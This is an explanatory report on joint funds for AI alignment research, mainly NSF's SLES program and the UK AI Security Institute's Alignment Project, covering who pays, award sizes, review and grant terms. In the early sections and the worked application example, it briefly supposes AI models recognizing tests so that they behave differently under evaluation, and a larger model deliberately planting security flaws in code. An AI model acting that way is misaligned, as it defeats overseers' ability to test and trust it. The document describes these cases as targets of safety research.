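# Joint government, philanthropy and industry funds for alignment research

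## What is a joint fund for alignment research?

A joint fund for AI alignment research is a grant program with a single call for proposals and contributions from at least two of government, philanthropy and industry. Some contributors give cash, while others give computing time or lend their own researchers. There are two main examples. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) ran the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program (SLES) in 2023 and 2024, partly with money from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. In July 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, launched the Alignment Project, which now has more than a dozen backers.

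### Alignment research

Alignment research is research on making AI systems act as their developers and users intend and remain under human oversight. The description in the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* also includes avoiding harmful side effects. Research is needed because developers train modern AI systems on data instead of writing their behavior line by line, and what a system learns may differ from what they wanted. The NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a call for research proposals, lists "competently achieving unintended objectives" among the ways a system can fail.

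AISI divides the field into two questions. The first is how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they attempt them, which researchers usually call control. For example, a separate program might inspect every command before it runs. The second is how to design systems that don't attempt such actions, which depends more on training.

One problem the field studies is how to infer a model's behavior after release from tests done beforehand. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reported in the second *International AI Safety Report* that models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. Suppose a company checks whether a coding assistant ever deletes files it has been told to leave alone, and the assistant passes a thousand trials. If the assistant can recognize the trials, perhaps from made-up file names,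 the company has learned little about how it behaves in ordinary use. To get better evidence, researchers can try to build tests without such giveaways, or look inside the model for signs that it processes a test differently from a real task. The NSF invited work of roughly this second kind when it asked for ways to inspect the internal logic of trained models for behavior that outside testing would miss.

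The programs do not all define the field in the same way. The NSF's call covered safety in general, in settings such as medicine, criminal justice and finance, but excluded research on defending systems against attackers. *AI Forge*, DARPA's official page for a newer American program, lists resistance to attack as one of three priorities, alongside control and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model). Money announced for "AI safety" may therefore fund a good deal of work that alignment researchers would not consider alignment.

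### Who pays, and what each funder brings

A research agency such as the NSF brings public legitimacy and peer review. An NSF program officer reads each proposal, usually with three to ten outside experts, and applicants receive the reviews whether or not they win. Universities are familiar with these awards and have offices that handle the paperwork. The process is slow, though, and the NSF tries to give applicants an answer within six months of the deadline.

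AI safety institutes are government bodies that study and test advanced AI. They have the public standing of a research agency but also employ their own specialists. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has recruited over 100 technical staff, some from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and has priority access to leading models, according to *The Alignment Project*, the fund's home page. It can therefore assign one of its researchers to help an applicant improve a proposal, which would be hard for an agency that covers all of science.

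Foundations can move quickly and take risks because they have no legislature or shareholders to persuade. A small staff can decide to fund work now on a danger that other funders find speculative. This freedom showed in how the two sides of SLES justified the program. The NSF pointed to the spread of machine learning into high-stakes settings, while Open Philanthropy filed its contribution under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence". Open Philanthropy recommended grants that were often paid by Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Foundations generally lack the systems to review hundreds of technical proposals and the authority that comes with a public competition.

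AI companies have the computers and the models. A university group with a clever idea about large models may be unable to test it because the experiment needs more specialized chips than the group can rent, or a kind of access that only the developer can give. Companies can provide the chips or the access without giving money. They also have a greater commercial stake in the findings than any other kind of funder.

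These tendencies have exceptions. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which backs the Alignment Project, is a public body that exists to fund high-risk research. The project's supporters also include venture investors who hope to put money into companies that sell alignment tools.

### Four ways to combine them

The simplest arrangement is a gift to an agency that regrants it. The donor transfers money, and the agency writes the call for proposals, organizes the review and signs the awards. Open Philanthropy did this when it recommended $5 million for the NSF to regrant through SLES. The donor gets a national competition with very little administrative work but gives up the choice of projects. Any influence it has probably comes while the parties are settling the wording of the call.

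Funders who want to keep that choice can share applications instead of money. Researchers fill in one form by one deadline, and every funder sees the same applications. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* states that each funder may "review and score applications according to their own criteria". The funders' contributions can also stay separate. CIFAR, a Canadian research organization, announced that the Canadian AI Safety Institute would give up to $1 million through it specifically for Canadian research. Strong proposals from elsewhere can't draw on that money, so not all of the fund's headline total is open to every applicant. Applicants still benefit, because one proposal reaches funders who might otherwise have each required a separate application.

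In-kind contributions are anything other than cash, most often credits, which are prepaid allowances for renting a provider's computers or querying its AI models. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, offered the Alignment Project up to £5 million in credits, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Staff time also counts, including the hours that AISI's researchers spend on other people's projects. In-kind contributions supplement some other arrangement, since somebody still has to choose the projects and pay the salaries. They are also hard to add up, because a credit's face value is based on the provider's own prices, it can be spent only with that provider, and it may cost the provider much less than its face value if the computers would otherwise stand idle.

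The last arrangement is a forum run by a nonprofit. Agencies, companies and universities join as members, and the nonprofit handles the calls for proposals and contracts that the members would find hard to manage together. In AI Forge, which the NSF developed with the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the nonprofit Riverside Research administers the competition and a Governing Council selects the teams. An intermediary can keep the funders at some distance from the researchers, but it is also one more organization that can fail. The Meridian Institute first administered the AI Safety Fund, a program that AI companies and philanthropies set up in 2023. When Meridian announced in June 2025 that it would close, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founding members had paid into the fund, took over its management, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*.

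### Matching, additionality and crowding out

Three terms from the economics of public funding come up whenever people argue about whether such arrangements work.

In a matching arrangement, one funder promises to add a set amount for every dollar that another gives, hoping to attract money that would not otherwise have been given. Funders sometimes ask applicants for matching funds too, which favors rich universities. In SLES, the NSF prohibited applicants from volunteering any.

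Additionality is the difference between what happened with a contribution and what would have happened without it. Crowding out occurs when one funder's money replaces money that another would have spent on the same thing.

How much safety research Open Philanthropy's $5 million gift to SLES added depends on what the NSF would have done without it. The NSF planned to spend $20 million on the program. Suppose that the gift was part of that sum. If the NSF would have run a $15 million program alone, the gift added $5 million of research. If the NSF would have spent the full $20 million anyway, the gift added no AI safety research and freed $5 million for other science, which is full crowding out. If there would have been no program without an outside partner, the gift brought about $20 million of safety research, but $15 million of that was diverted from other work the NSF would have supported.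 The accounts look the same in all three cases, and funders seldom publish the evidence needed to tell them apart.

### The programs and their size

The table gives the four programs in order of their start.

| Program | Dates | Main contributors | Announced size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (SLES) | 2023–2024 | NSF; Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures | $20 million planned |
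| AI Safety Fund | From October 2023 | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI; Schmidt Sciences, the Packard and Patrick J. McGovern foundations, and the investor Jaan Tallinn | Over $10 million |
| Alignment Project | From July 2025 | AISI and other public bodies in the UK, Canada and Australia; OpenAI, Microsoft, AWS and Anthropic; philanthropies and private investors | Over £15 million at launch, £27 million by February 2026 |
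| AI Forge | From 2026 | DARPA, the NSF and other US government sponsors, with companies as participants in the forum | Up to $1.5 million per project in the first cycle |

AI Forge is a borderline case. DARPA describes it as a forum whose industry, university and government participants will fund research together, but its website lists thirteen government sponsors, well over a hundred universities and no companies as participants. Unless companies contribute money, models or staff, it is a government program with an unusual administrator.

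The sums in the last column are also not strictly comparable. The NSF's $20 million was a planned amount, subject to available funds, and a set of awards later announced by NSF officials came to $10.9 million for 11 projects. The Alignment Project's total grew as new backers joined, and the largest addition with a published figure was £5.6 million from OpenAI. In February 2026 AISI called the £27 million "available"; its website later described over £27 million as "awarded". The UK government did not make clear at the launch whether the original £15 million included the AWS credits.

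These amounts are small compared with what large technology companies now spend on the equipment behind AI. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX at up to $828 billion for 2026 alone. Three of the programs total about $70 million over several years, even at a generous $1.50 to the pound. This total excludes AI Forge, which has a limit per project. The $70 million is less than one ten-thousandth of the companies' figure, or about 45 minutes of their spending.

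The comparison is a little unfair. Capital spending buys buildings and chips, some of them for purposes other than AI, whereas research grants mostly pay people, and the number of people who can do this work is limited. The companies also fund alignment research internally. In the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, Mia Glaese, a vice president of research at OpenAI, described the company's contribution as a complement to its internal work. The companies' in-house spending on alignment would be a better comparison than their spending on data centers.

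Still, some of the same companies appear on both sides. Amazon expects to spend $220 billion on capital investments in 2026. At that rate, it spends the equivalent of its £5 million in credits for the Alignment Project in under 20 minutes.

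## How did the NSF and Open Philanthropy run a program together?

SLES's advocates reported that negotiating the program took a year. The NSF posted the solicitation, the official document that invites proposals and sets the rules, on February 27, 2023. The talks therefore probably began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release that November brought AI to a wide public.

The NSF and Open Philanthropy came to the program with different concerns. The NSF was prompted by the safety of autonomous systems in control and robotics, according to the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), which grew out of a meeting of the program's investigators. A self-driving car that misreads a pedestrian is already a danger, and engineers have long tried to prove in advance that such machines will stay within safe limits. Open Philanthropy was more concerned with the risks of advanced AI.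 Robots and advanced AI can both do well on a fixed set of tests and still fail in conditions that nobody tested, so both funders could accept a program about that problem.

### What Open Philanthropy paid

Open Philanthropy appears to have published no grant to the program beyond its $5 million gift. The gift was a quarter of the $20 million that the NSF planned to spend, split evenly between fiscal years 2023 and 2024. Its share of actual spending is uncertain because only the first round of awards has a published total.

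Nobody outside the partnership can tell which projects the gift paid for. The NSF told all award holders to acknowledge both sources of support in their reports and publications. It gave them all the same model sentence, which credits the two philanthropic partners with part of the money. At the average size of the first awards, $5 million would cover about five projects, but there is no public list of the projects it funded.

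The NSF offered awards of two sizes. A Foundation project could cost up to $800,000 over up to three years, and the NSF expected to fund up to five at each deadline. A Synergy project could cost between $800,001 and $1.5 million over up to four years, with up to four awards at each deadline. The budget of $10 million a year was exactly enough for five Foundation awards ($4 million) and four Synergy awards ($6 million) at their maximum size, so the NSF had in effect assumed that every winner would ask for the maximum.

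These grants are useful but ordinary for a computer science department. A maximum Foundation award is worth about $267,000 a year. The NSF set no special limit on indirect costs, the part of a grant that a university keeps for buildings and administration. The rest might pay for two doctoral students and a professor's summer salary, but it would not rent many of the chips that companies use to train their largest models.

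### What an applicant had to write

Applicants had 15 pages to describe a project, including required sections titled "Components", "Rationale", "Safety Plan" and "Validation". If one was missing, the NSF would return the proposal without review.

For example, a team that wants to keep delivery drones away from people would describe, under "Components", the parts of the drone that learn from data, such as a neural network that finds people in camera images. The team would also have to explain why a learned part is appropriate. It could say that nobody can write out rules for what a person looks like from above.

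Under "Rationale", the team explains in plain language what it means by safety for the whole system, and why that matters. The definition has to be precise enough to check. For example, the team might promise that the drone will come within two meters of a person on fewer than one flight in a million. Promising that the neural network recognizes 99.9% of people would not be enough, because the network is only one part of the system, and a drone can see someone and still be unable to stop in time.

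The "Safety Plan" covers the conditions under which the promise holds, such as daylight and moderate wind, and a method for determining to what extent the drone keeps it. The method must be at least partly automated or interactive, so a committee of experts reading the code would not qualify. "Validation" is the plan for checking whether the method works, through simulation, prototypes and tests on working systems, which can be small-scale. The NSF was stricter with Synergy projects, whose plans had to include experiments on an actual learning-enabled system. It would return a proposal without review if the plan relied on simulation alone.

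Reviewers assessed these four parts and also applied the NSF's two criteria for all proposals, intellectual merit (what the work could add to knowledge) and broader impacts (what it could do for society). The fixed headings made vague proposals harder to defend. For example, a team that promised "more trustworthy AI" would have had to define the property it wanted and explain how to tell whether it had succeeded.

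The format suits drones better than chatbots because a drone's physical conditions, such as distance and wind speed, can be measured. A chatbot answers questions from anyone about anything, so it is much less clear what its full range of conditions is or which of its sentences count as unsafe. The NSF partly allowed for this by accepting definitions of safety based on experiment instead of mathematics, but applicants who worked on language models still had more to explain in the same 15 pages.

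### Who held which powers

The donor had no vote on the awards, but it could watch the process closely. The table shows what each side could do at each stage.

| Stage | NSF | Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the call | Negotiated the program and issued the solicitation | Negotiated the program and agreed on joint goals |
| Applications | Received and checked the proposals | Could read the proposals; their employees could not take part in any |
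| Review | Chose the reviewers and ran the process | Could observe, and could read panel summaries and reviews without the reviewers' names |
| Decision | Made the awards | None |
| After the award | Received annual and final project reports | Received information from those reports |

At the NSF, a program officer chose the outside reviewers, considered their advice and recommended an award or a rejection. The reviewers only advised, so the program officer had some discretion, for instance when two proposals had similar reviews. A division director acted on the recommendation. A separate office then checked the finances, and only an officer there could commit the agency's money.

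Keeping Open Philanthropy out of the decision protected the competition from favoritism and the suspicion of it. A foundation with firm views about which dangers matter may prefer researchers who share them, and it is free to do so with its own grants, but three quarters of the planned money for SLES was public. If Open Philanthropy had picked the winners, taxpayers would have been paying for a private organization's choices. The awards would also have been less valuable to young academics, because part of an NSF award's value to them is that it shows the approval of independent experts.

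The right to observe let Open Philanthropy see whether the panels took safety seriously or treated the program as another source of money for machine learning in general. It could not correct a panel's mistakes, but it could consider what it had seen when deciding whether to give the NSF more money.

Open Philanthropy may have found the proposals more useful than the reviews. A foundation that wants to support safety research has to find people who can do it, and here academics had submitted enough research plans to occupy several review panels. Experts had then commented on each plan. The solicitation did not bar Open Philanthropy from approaching a rejected applicant and funding the project on its own. Whether it ever did so is not public.

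This access had a drawback for applicants, because their unpublished ideas went to a private organization as well as to the government. The NSF did at least tell them beforehand, by describing the arrangement in the solicitation.

The NSF withheld reviewers' names from Open Philanthropy, as it does from applicants, so that reviewers could be candid. Reviewers are experts in the field, and some might hope for a grant from Open Philanthropy themselves. They should be able to call the donor's favorite line of research a dead end without worrying about who will read the review.

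The bar on the partners' employees was unusually broad. It covered unpaid collaboration and letters of support as well as paid work, and extended to participation "via any other means". The rule kept people who could read every proposal from competing against them. It also ruled out letters of support from the donor, because reviewers would have inferred which project one of the funders wanted, even if the letter's author didn't intend that.

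However, the ban applied only to employees. A professor whose laboratory already depended on Open Philanthropy's grants could still apply, and could serve as a reviewer unless the NSF's usual conflict-of-interest checks prevented it. A wider ban would have been hard to justify because it would have excluded researchers for having worked on AI safety before. Still, the donor was less separate from the competition than the ban's strict wording suggests.

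To help with those checks, applicants had to list everyone connected with a project, including unpaid consultants and members of advisory committees. Program officers used the lists when choosing reviewers. Applicants could also suggest reviewers or name people they didn't want, but program officers didn't have to follow these requests.

Other rules kept a few well-known people from dominating the program. An investigator could appear in only one proposal at each deadline, even as a consultant, and could hold a leading or senior role in no more than two awards over the life of the program. The NSF did not limit how many proposals a university could submit.

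The acknowledgment rule let readers of a paper see who had paid for the research. Investigators also had to send the NSF annual reports and a final report, and a late report could delay further payments and any other proposals they had pending. Because the NSF shared information from these reports, Open Philanthropy could follow the projects without contacting the researchers, who might have found it hard to refuse a donor's request. The public gets only a short account of the outcomes, which the investigator writes and the NSF posts without editing.

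None of these rules limited what the donor could ask for during the year of negotiation, when it could still have withdrawn. The solicitation refers to the "joint goals" of the three organizations but does not show who proposed which passage.

### The first round

Researchers had about three months to prepare for the first deadline, May 26, 2023. The NSF (2023) held a webinar for them on April 5. Michael Littman, the director of the NSF's Division of Information and Intelligent Systems, was pleased with the response and spoke of "some really fantastic proposals", according to the Potomac Officers Club's *NSF Pursuing AI-Based Safe Learning-Enabled Systems Research*. The NSF does not seem to have published the number of proposals, which would show how competitive the program was.

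The NSF announced $10.9 million for the first projects on October 31, 2023, a little over five months after the deadline and within its six-month target. An article by Cooper (2024) on the same announcement is wrongly dated June 28, 2024. *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants* (Mallon, 2023) had already described two of the awards, both at the University of Pennsylvania and one of each size, by December 2023.

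The NSF listed 11 projects averaging about $990,000 each, for a total of about $10.9 million. It had expected to make about nine awards totaling $10 million. The announcement does not separate Foundation from Synergy projects, but at least three must have been Synergy projects, because Foundation awards were limited to $800,000 and Synergy awards to $1.5 million. Eight Foundation and three Synergy projects at those limits would total exactly $10.9 million.

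That may well be the actual mix, since applicants tend to ask for the maximum, although smaller budgets would allow for more Synergy projects. If it is right, the NSF funded more small projects and fewer large ones than it had planned. Either way, it exceeded at least one of its limits, because five Foundation awards and four Synergy awards, the most it had planned, add up to only nine.

Six of the 11 projects involve two or three institutions. The NSF often gives each institution in a joint project its own grant and number, so someone counting awards in a database may count one project two or three times.

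### The second round

The second deadline was January 16, 2024. The NSF seems to have published no list of winners like the one from October 2023, but the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* confirms that the program selected investigators in both 2023 and 2024. Individual award records give some details.

CPS-VO's *Whitebox Testing, Debugging, and Repairing for Multi-module Autonomous Vehicles*, a page on a website for researchers of computer-controlled physical systems, lists two awards. One went to Purdue University for testing self-driving vehicles, and the other to Georgia Tech for combining two kinds of machine learning. Both run from October 1, 2024, to September 30, 2027. Neither project was among the 11 from the first round.

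Award sizes varied, as in the first round. The University of New Hampshire's *Learning Safe Policy from Human Demonstrations to Support Robot-Assisted Aging-in-Place* records an award of $1,499,417, dated August 30, 2024. That is $583 below the Synergy limit, which gives some support to the idea that applicants ask for the maximum. Georgia Tech's grant, part of a joint project, was $400,000, according to the university's *AE Professor’s Research Aims to Improve Decision-Making in Artificial Intelligence*. If one partner received an equal share, the project's grants would total $800,000, the Foundation limit.

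The best guide to the number of projects is the agenda of the February 26, 2025 investigators' meeting, which led to the workshop report. SLES required award holders to budget for an annual meeting of this kind. The ASSET Center's *NSF Workshop on the Science of Safe AI* lists 21 short talks by SLES investigators. Comparing the speakers and titles with the 2023 announcement suggests that 12 talks came from ten of the 11 first-round projects, two of which had two speakers each. The other nine talks came from teams not named in that announcement, including the New Hampshire and Purdue teams and a partner in the Georgia Tech project.

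Nine is also the number of awards the NSF had planned for the year. This agreement is encouraging, but the agenda may leave out some second-round projects, since Princeton University's first-round project had no talk. Some talks also match their projects only loosely, because investigators often spoke about one result rather than the whole project. For example, Harvard University's speaker discussed the limits of watermarking, which hides a signal in AI-generated material so that others can recognize it, but the NSF's description of the Harvard project does not mention watermarks.

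If the NSF kept to its plan of $20 million, about $9.1 million remained for the second round. Nine projects would have cost about $1 million each, very close to the first-round average. Added to the official first-round count, these nine bring the SLES total to roughly 20 projects, two more than the NSF had planned. The second-round count could be off by a few.

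## How does the Alignment Project turn many funders' money into grants?

Unlike SLES, which had one donor giving money to one agency, the Alignment Project has 16 named backers. Some have kept some control over their own share of the money. AISI runs a single competition for all 16, so applicants deal mostly with AISI, regardless of who funds their grant.

### From £15 million to £27 million

The fund opened on July 30, 2025. The UK government announced "over £15 million", and the Government of Canada (2025) put the figure more exactly at £15.9 million, or C$29 million. This was a lot for alignment research. According to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, £15 million was worth about $20 million, while Open Philanthropy had funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects the year before. (Open Philanthropy is Transformer's main funder.) The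 sum was modest by government standards. One of the backers, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), already had its own £59 million AI safety program.

At the launch, the UK government invited more funders to join. Six had done so by February 2026, when the total passed £27 million.

| Kind of backer | Joined by July 2025 | Joined by February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Governments and publicly supported bodies | AISI; the Canadian AI Safety Institute; CIFAR; UK Research and Innovation; ARIA | The Australian government's AI Safety Institute |
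| Companies | AWS; Anthropic | OpenAI; Microsoft |
| Philanthropies and investors | Schmidt Sciences; Halcyon Futures; the Safe AI Fund | The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund; Sympatico Ventures; Renaissance Philanthropy |

The project probably has fewer separate contributions than named backers. The Canadian AI Safety Institute and CIFAR account for one contribution, because the institute pays its C$1 million through CIFAR. Renaissance Philanthropy helps administer OpenAI's grant, according to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. It may not have added any money of its own.

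Only three contributions have public amounts. OpenAI gave $7.5 million (£5.6 million), AWS offered up to £5 million in credits, and Canada's C$1 million was worth about £550,000 at the exchange rate implied by its government's announcement. These add up to about £11 million, which leaves roughly £16 million with no published breakdown. That remainder includes AISI's contribution, so the announcements don't show how much of the fund is public money.

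Two Canadian announcements suggest different answers about whether the total includes the credits. *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative* (Davidson, 2025) lists them as an addition to the original £15 million. The Canadian government, however, named AWS among the investors behind the £15.9 million, and credits are AWS's only known contribution. If the £27 million includes the credits, about £22 million is left for everything else.

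OpenAI provided nearly half of the £12 million that arrived between the launch and February. Its grant shows why a fund with more good proposals than money can attract new backers. AISI already had proposals that experts had reviewed, so OpenAI could pay for extra projects without writing a call for proposals or finding reviewers. OpenAI said its money would increase the number of vetted projects in the current round and would not influence how AISI selected them.

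In March 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, described the £27 million in a third way, besides "available" and "awarded". He told Parliament in a written answer that the consortium was "distributing up to £27m" (reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

The wording affects any estimate of typical grant size. If the first 60 projects received the whole £27 million, they got £450,000 each on average. If £5 million of that was credits, the average without them was about £367,000. Either average would be lower if AISI had kept some of the money for the second round it was then planning. "Up to" may be the safest description, since some researchers will not use all their credits and some projects will end early.

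### Applying in 1,200 words

Suppose a university computer scientist wants £450,000 to build a small AI model that reads code written by a larger model and flags security flaws the larger model may have inserted on purpose.

She first confirms that her university is eligible, then fills in an expression of interest. The AI Security Institute allowed up to 500 words on the problem and her solution, 500 on what the project would produce and when, and 200 on the budget. She also lists up to five relevant earlier works by her and her collaborators. By comparison, SLES applicants had 15 pages for the project description alone.

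She had six weeks to do this, from the launch to September 10, 2025, and could ask questions about the rules only in the first two. AISI published its answers, without the details of anyone's project, so that no applicant gained an advantage from a private reply. Those answers make up the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), the fullest public account of how the fund works.

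Unlike SLES, the Alignment Project let researchers submit several expressions of interest if the projects were distinct. Universities could submit as many as they liked. The short form and loose limits probably help explain why the project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions.

AISI checked each applicant's eligibility, legal registration and finances. Eligible applications then went to its research sponsors, the AISI researchers who would later work with the shortlisted teams. The sponsors judged them against five criteria:

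- **Relevance:** The work must fit the fund's aims. The computer scientist's project would fit, because it is about stopping an AI system from doing harm even when it tries to.
- **Feasibility:** She needs a realistic plan for the time and money available, and some account of what could go wrong. For example, she has to find or make enough examples of deliberately planted flaws to train her model.
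- **Innovation:** The project has to go beyond small improvements to existing work. A slightly more accurate version of a current code scanner would probably fail.
- **Actionability:** The research must have tangible outputs and a route to being used. She might promise software that an AI company could run before it accepts a model's code.
- **Capacity:** Her team needs the right expertise and a good track record, and the budget has to be reasonable for the work.

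An application had to meet all five criteria, so a brilliant idea could not make up for a team that seemed unable to carry it out, as it might have under a points system. Favoring consistently solid proposals is sensible for public money, but the rule may exclude a few long shots that a foundation would have funded.

If more of the 800 applications had met every pass mark than there was money to fund, somebody would still have had to rank them. The UK AI Security Institute told applicants that it would judge expressions of interest "holistically" and shortlist those likely to win funding in the end. So the five criteria probably worked as a minimum standard, with a more general judgment applied on top of them.

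The capacity test was also harder for newcomers to pass. AISI encouraged people who had never considered alignment to apply, but warned that those without evidence of relevant expertise and completed work were less likely to succeed. Someone leaving a software job to try research for the first time had much less to show than an established economist.

AISI planned to announce the shortlist on September 17 or 18, about a week after the deadline. If every applicant used the full word allowance, the sponsors had almost a million words to read. They could start on early submissions before the deadline, but academics tend not to submit early. If AISI kept to this timetable, the sponsors must have read many applications quickly.

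### The research sponsor

AISI shortlisted 101 applications and assigned each a research sponsor according to its subject. Under the timetable, the shortlisted applicants had four weeks, until October 15, to expand their 1,200-word applications into full proposals with detailed budgets.

The sponsor's job was to help them do it, which could mean narrowing the research question, commenting on the methods, pointing out risks and adjusting the budget to fit the work. Sponsors also checked the full application before the team submitted it. In the example, a sponsor might point out that planted flaws written by humans look different from those written by an AI model, and suggest that the computer scientist test her tool on both. Otherwise, she would have learned this only from a rejection or halfway through the project.

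Sponsors are most useful to people from other fields. A good mathematician may not know which version of an alignment problem AI developers have already dealt with, or which assumptions would make a proof useless in practice. The AI Security Institute said sponsors help with each project's execution plan, budget and "theory of change", meaning the steps by which the research is supposed to make AI safer.

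After the team submitted its full application, a panel that excluded sponsors assessed it and made recommendations, and a selection board made the final decisions. AISI excluded sponsors to avoid what it called "advocacy bias". Someone who has spent a month improving a proposal will naturally want it to win. Sponsors also could not tell applicants the result.

This separation is useful, but it came late in the process. At least 740 applications failed in the first round, about 94% of them before the shortlist, when the sponsors were reviewing quality. Some of those will have failed the eligibility checks before any quality review. Even so, AISI's researchers did most of the sorting, and the panel could recommend only projects they had already passed. The application guidance also describes the panel as independent of the sponsors, which doesn't necessarily mean independent of AISI. SLES relied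 more on outside reviewers.

Unlike the NSF, AISI gave unsuccessful applicants no individual feedback. This is understandable, since spending half an hour on each of the 800 applications would have taken one person about ten weeks. But around 700 teams were turned away without learning whether the problem was their idea or how they had explained it.

### The chances of winning

AISI published a rounded number of applications, "800+", so the first-stage and overall success rates are upper limits.

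| Stage | Number | Share of the previous stage | Share of all applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressions of interest | Over 800 | – | – |
| Shortlisted for a full application | 101 | At most 12.6% | At most 12.6% |
| Funded | 60 | 59% | At most 7.5% |

At most, about one applicant in 13 won. Seven out of eight teams stopped after the short expression of interest, which saved researchers a lot of work. If an expression of interest takes two days and a full proposal takes 15, applicants spent about 3,100 working days in total, with 1,600 on the first stage and 1,500 on the second. If all 800 had written full proposals, they would have spent 12,000 days. These times are guesses, but the saving would be large under any plausible ones.

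The 59% success rate in the second stage partly reflects the money that arrived after the launch. At an average of £450,000 per project, the original £15 million would have paid for about 33 projects instead of 60. About a third of the shortlist, and about 4% of all applicants, would have won grants. At that average, OpenAI's £5.6 million was enough for about 12 projects.

AISI had planned to tell applicants its decisions between November 5 and 19, 2025, and publicly announced the 60 winners in February 2026. At least some winners knew before the announcement, since the ELLIS Institute (2026), a research institute in Tübingen, Germany, reported its grant on February 10. AISI hoped projects would start within about two weeks of signing an agreement, but would accept later dates for teams that had to recruit.

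### One competition, several pots

Applicants filled in one form, but each backer could use its own scoring, accept different kinds of applicants and pay in different ways. To win a grant, a proposal therefore had to be good enough for the competition and also suit a funder that still had money.

Suppose the selection board has a ranked list and enough money for 60 projects. If the backers that accept companies have already committed their money, a startup in 50th place might get nothing while a university team in 62nd place wins a grant. This could not happen with a single pot and a single ranking. AISI has not published its rankings, so outsiders cannot tell how often the source of the money changed who got a grant.

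Canadian projects are the clearest case of a separate pot of money. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) lists four of them, each with C$165,000 for one year and a possible second year. That is about £90,000, a fifth of the fund's overall average of £450,000. The grants may be smaller mainly because four teams had to share C$1 million, not because the researchers needed less.

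CIFAR's money would not cover two full years of all four projects. The first year costs C$660,000, and extending all four would bring the total to C$1.32 million, so CIFAR would have to find more money or extend only two. CIFAR also counts the four among the 16 projects in its own AI safety research program, so anyone adding up what different governments fund could count them twice.

Companies could apply, but only some backers would consider them, and on additional terms. AISI told applicants that universities and nonprofits would typically receive grants, while companies might be offered venture capital. Venture capital investors receive equity, a share of the company's ownership, in return for their money. If the computer scientist had founded a startup to sell her code-checking tool, an investor might offer £450,000 for a tenth of the company, whereas a grant would not require her to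 give up any ownership.

Grants and venture capital also encourage different work. A grant can pay for a negative result, such as proof that small models can't reliably catch a larger one misbehaving. Investors need the company to become worth more, which usually requires a product it can sell. Some alignment tools may well be such products, but a proof that they don't work would not be. The fund's official totals don't show how much of the money, if any, is venture capital.

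The backers also differed on how long projects should last. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) recommended four to six months for projects it paid for directly, while the recommended range for the fund in general was six to 24 months. Four months is very short for academic research, since a university can take that long to hire a postdoctoral researcher. AISI seems to have written some of its rules for the shorter projects. *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance*, which it published, excludes long-term equipment because projects should last "4 to 6 months only".

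The recommended project length turned out to be flexible. The ELLIS Institute's two-year grant from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which AISI is part of, pays for five full-time researchers to study whether AI models can tell when someone is testing them. Either AISI relaxed its preference after seeing the proposals, or the department could fund longer projects than the early guidance suggested.

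### What a winner agrees to

A winning university signs a funding agreement with the funder or funders paying for the grant. It has two weeks to return the agreement, and the terms are typically not negotiable. Because the agreement is with the university and not the researcher, it ends if the researcher moves to another university.

The fund pays all eligible costs, including salaries, computing, travel and small equipment. It also pays overheads, or indirect costs. A university can claim a flat 20% of its labor costs, which saves some paperwork, or submit its own calculation for AISI to check. On a project with £300,000 of salaries, the flat rate adds £60,000.

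The fund does not pay for training, because it expects teams to have the skills already. It also does not pay for contingencies, which is harder on foreign universities than on British ones. Foreign universities have to convert their budgets into pounds when they apply, and they receive the grant in pounds. If a German institute budgets for €500,000 of salaries and the pound then falls by 5% against the euro, it is €25,000 short and has no reserve in the grant. It can ask for more money, but AISI does not promise any.

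Payment comes monthly in arrears, so the host organization has to pay its staff first and claim the money back. Payment also depends on reports about agreed milestones. This hardly matters to a large university, but a small nonprofit with a monthly payroll of £30,000 might need £60,000 in the bank if each claim takes another month to process. AISI may make one payment in advance in exceptional circumstances. It also checks applicants' finances before awarding anything, so an organization without reserves could fail that check or, if it passes, struggle to cover its costs while waiting to be paid.

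At this point the research sponsor usually returns and holds monthly calls to discuss progress. AISI offers the sponsor as an expert to "bounce ideas off", but the sponsor also follows the project for the funder, and the two roles can conflict. A researcher whose main experiment has failed would benefit from telling the sponsor at once, but might hesitate if the next payment depends on a milestone. If a team can't finish, the funders hold a review and may end the grant or ask for part of the money back, unless there is a good reason. Much depends on whether they accept a failed experiment as a good reason, as they should in research this uncertain.

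At the end of the project, the team submits a report, and AISI checks whether the team has delivered what it agreed to. The deliverables can be papers, code, experiments or prototypes.

The researchers' side owns any intellectual property the project produces, such as software or inventions. In return, the Alignment Project gets a worldwide license to use it without paying. The license is non-exclusive, so the owner can still sell the results or license them to others. The UK AI Security Institute calls the license "irrecoverable", presumably meaning that the owner can't withdraw it.

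The license is "sub-licensable", which may be its most important feature, because the Project can pass its rights on to others. If the computer scientist's tool works, the Project could let an AI company use it free of charge, even if her university had hoped to sell it to that company. This would be good for safety because a useful tool could spread quickly, but less good for a startup whose only product is the tool. The published guidance doesn't explain who holds the license on behalf of the 16 backers, or whether there are limits on who can receive the rights.

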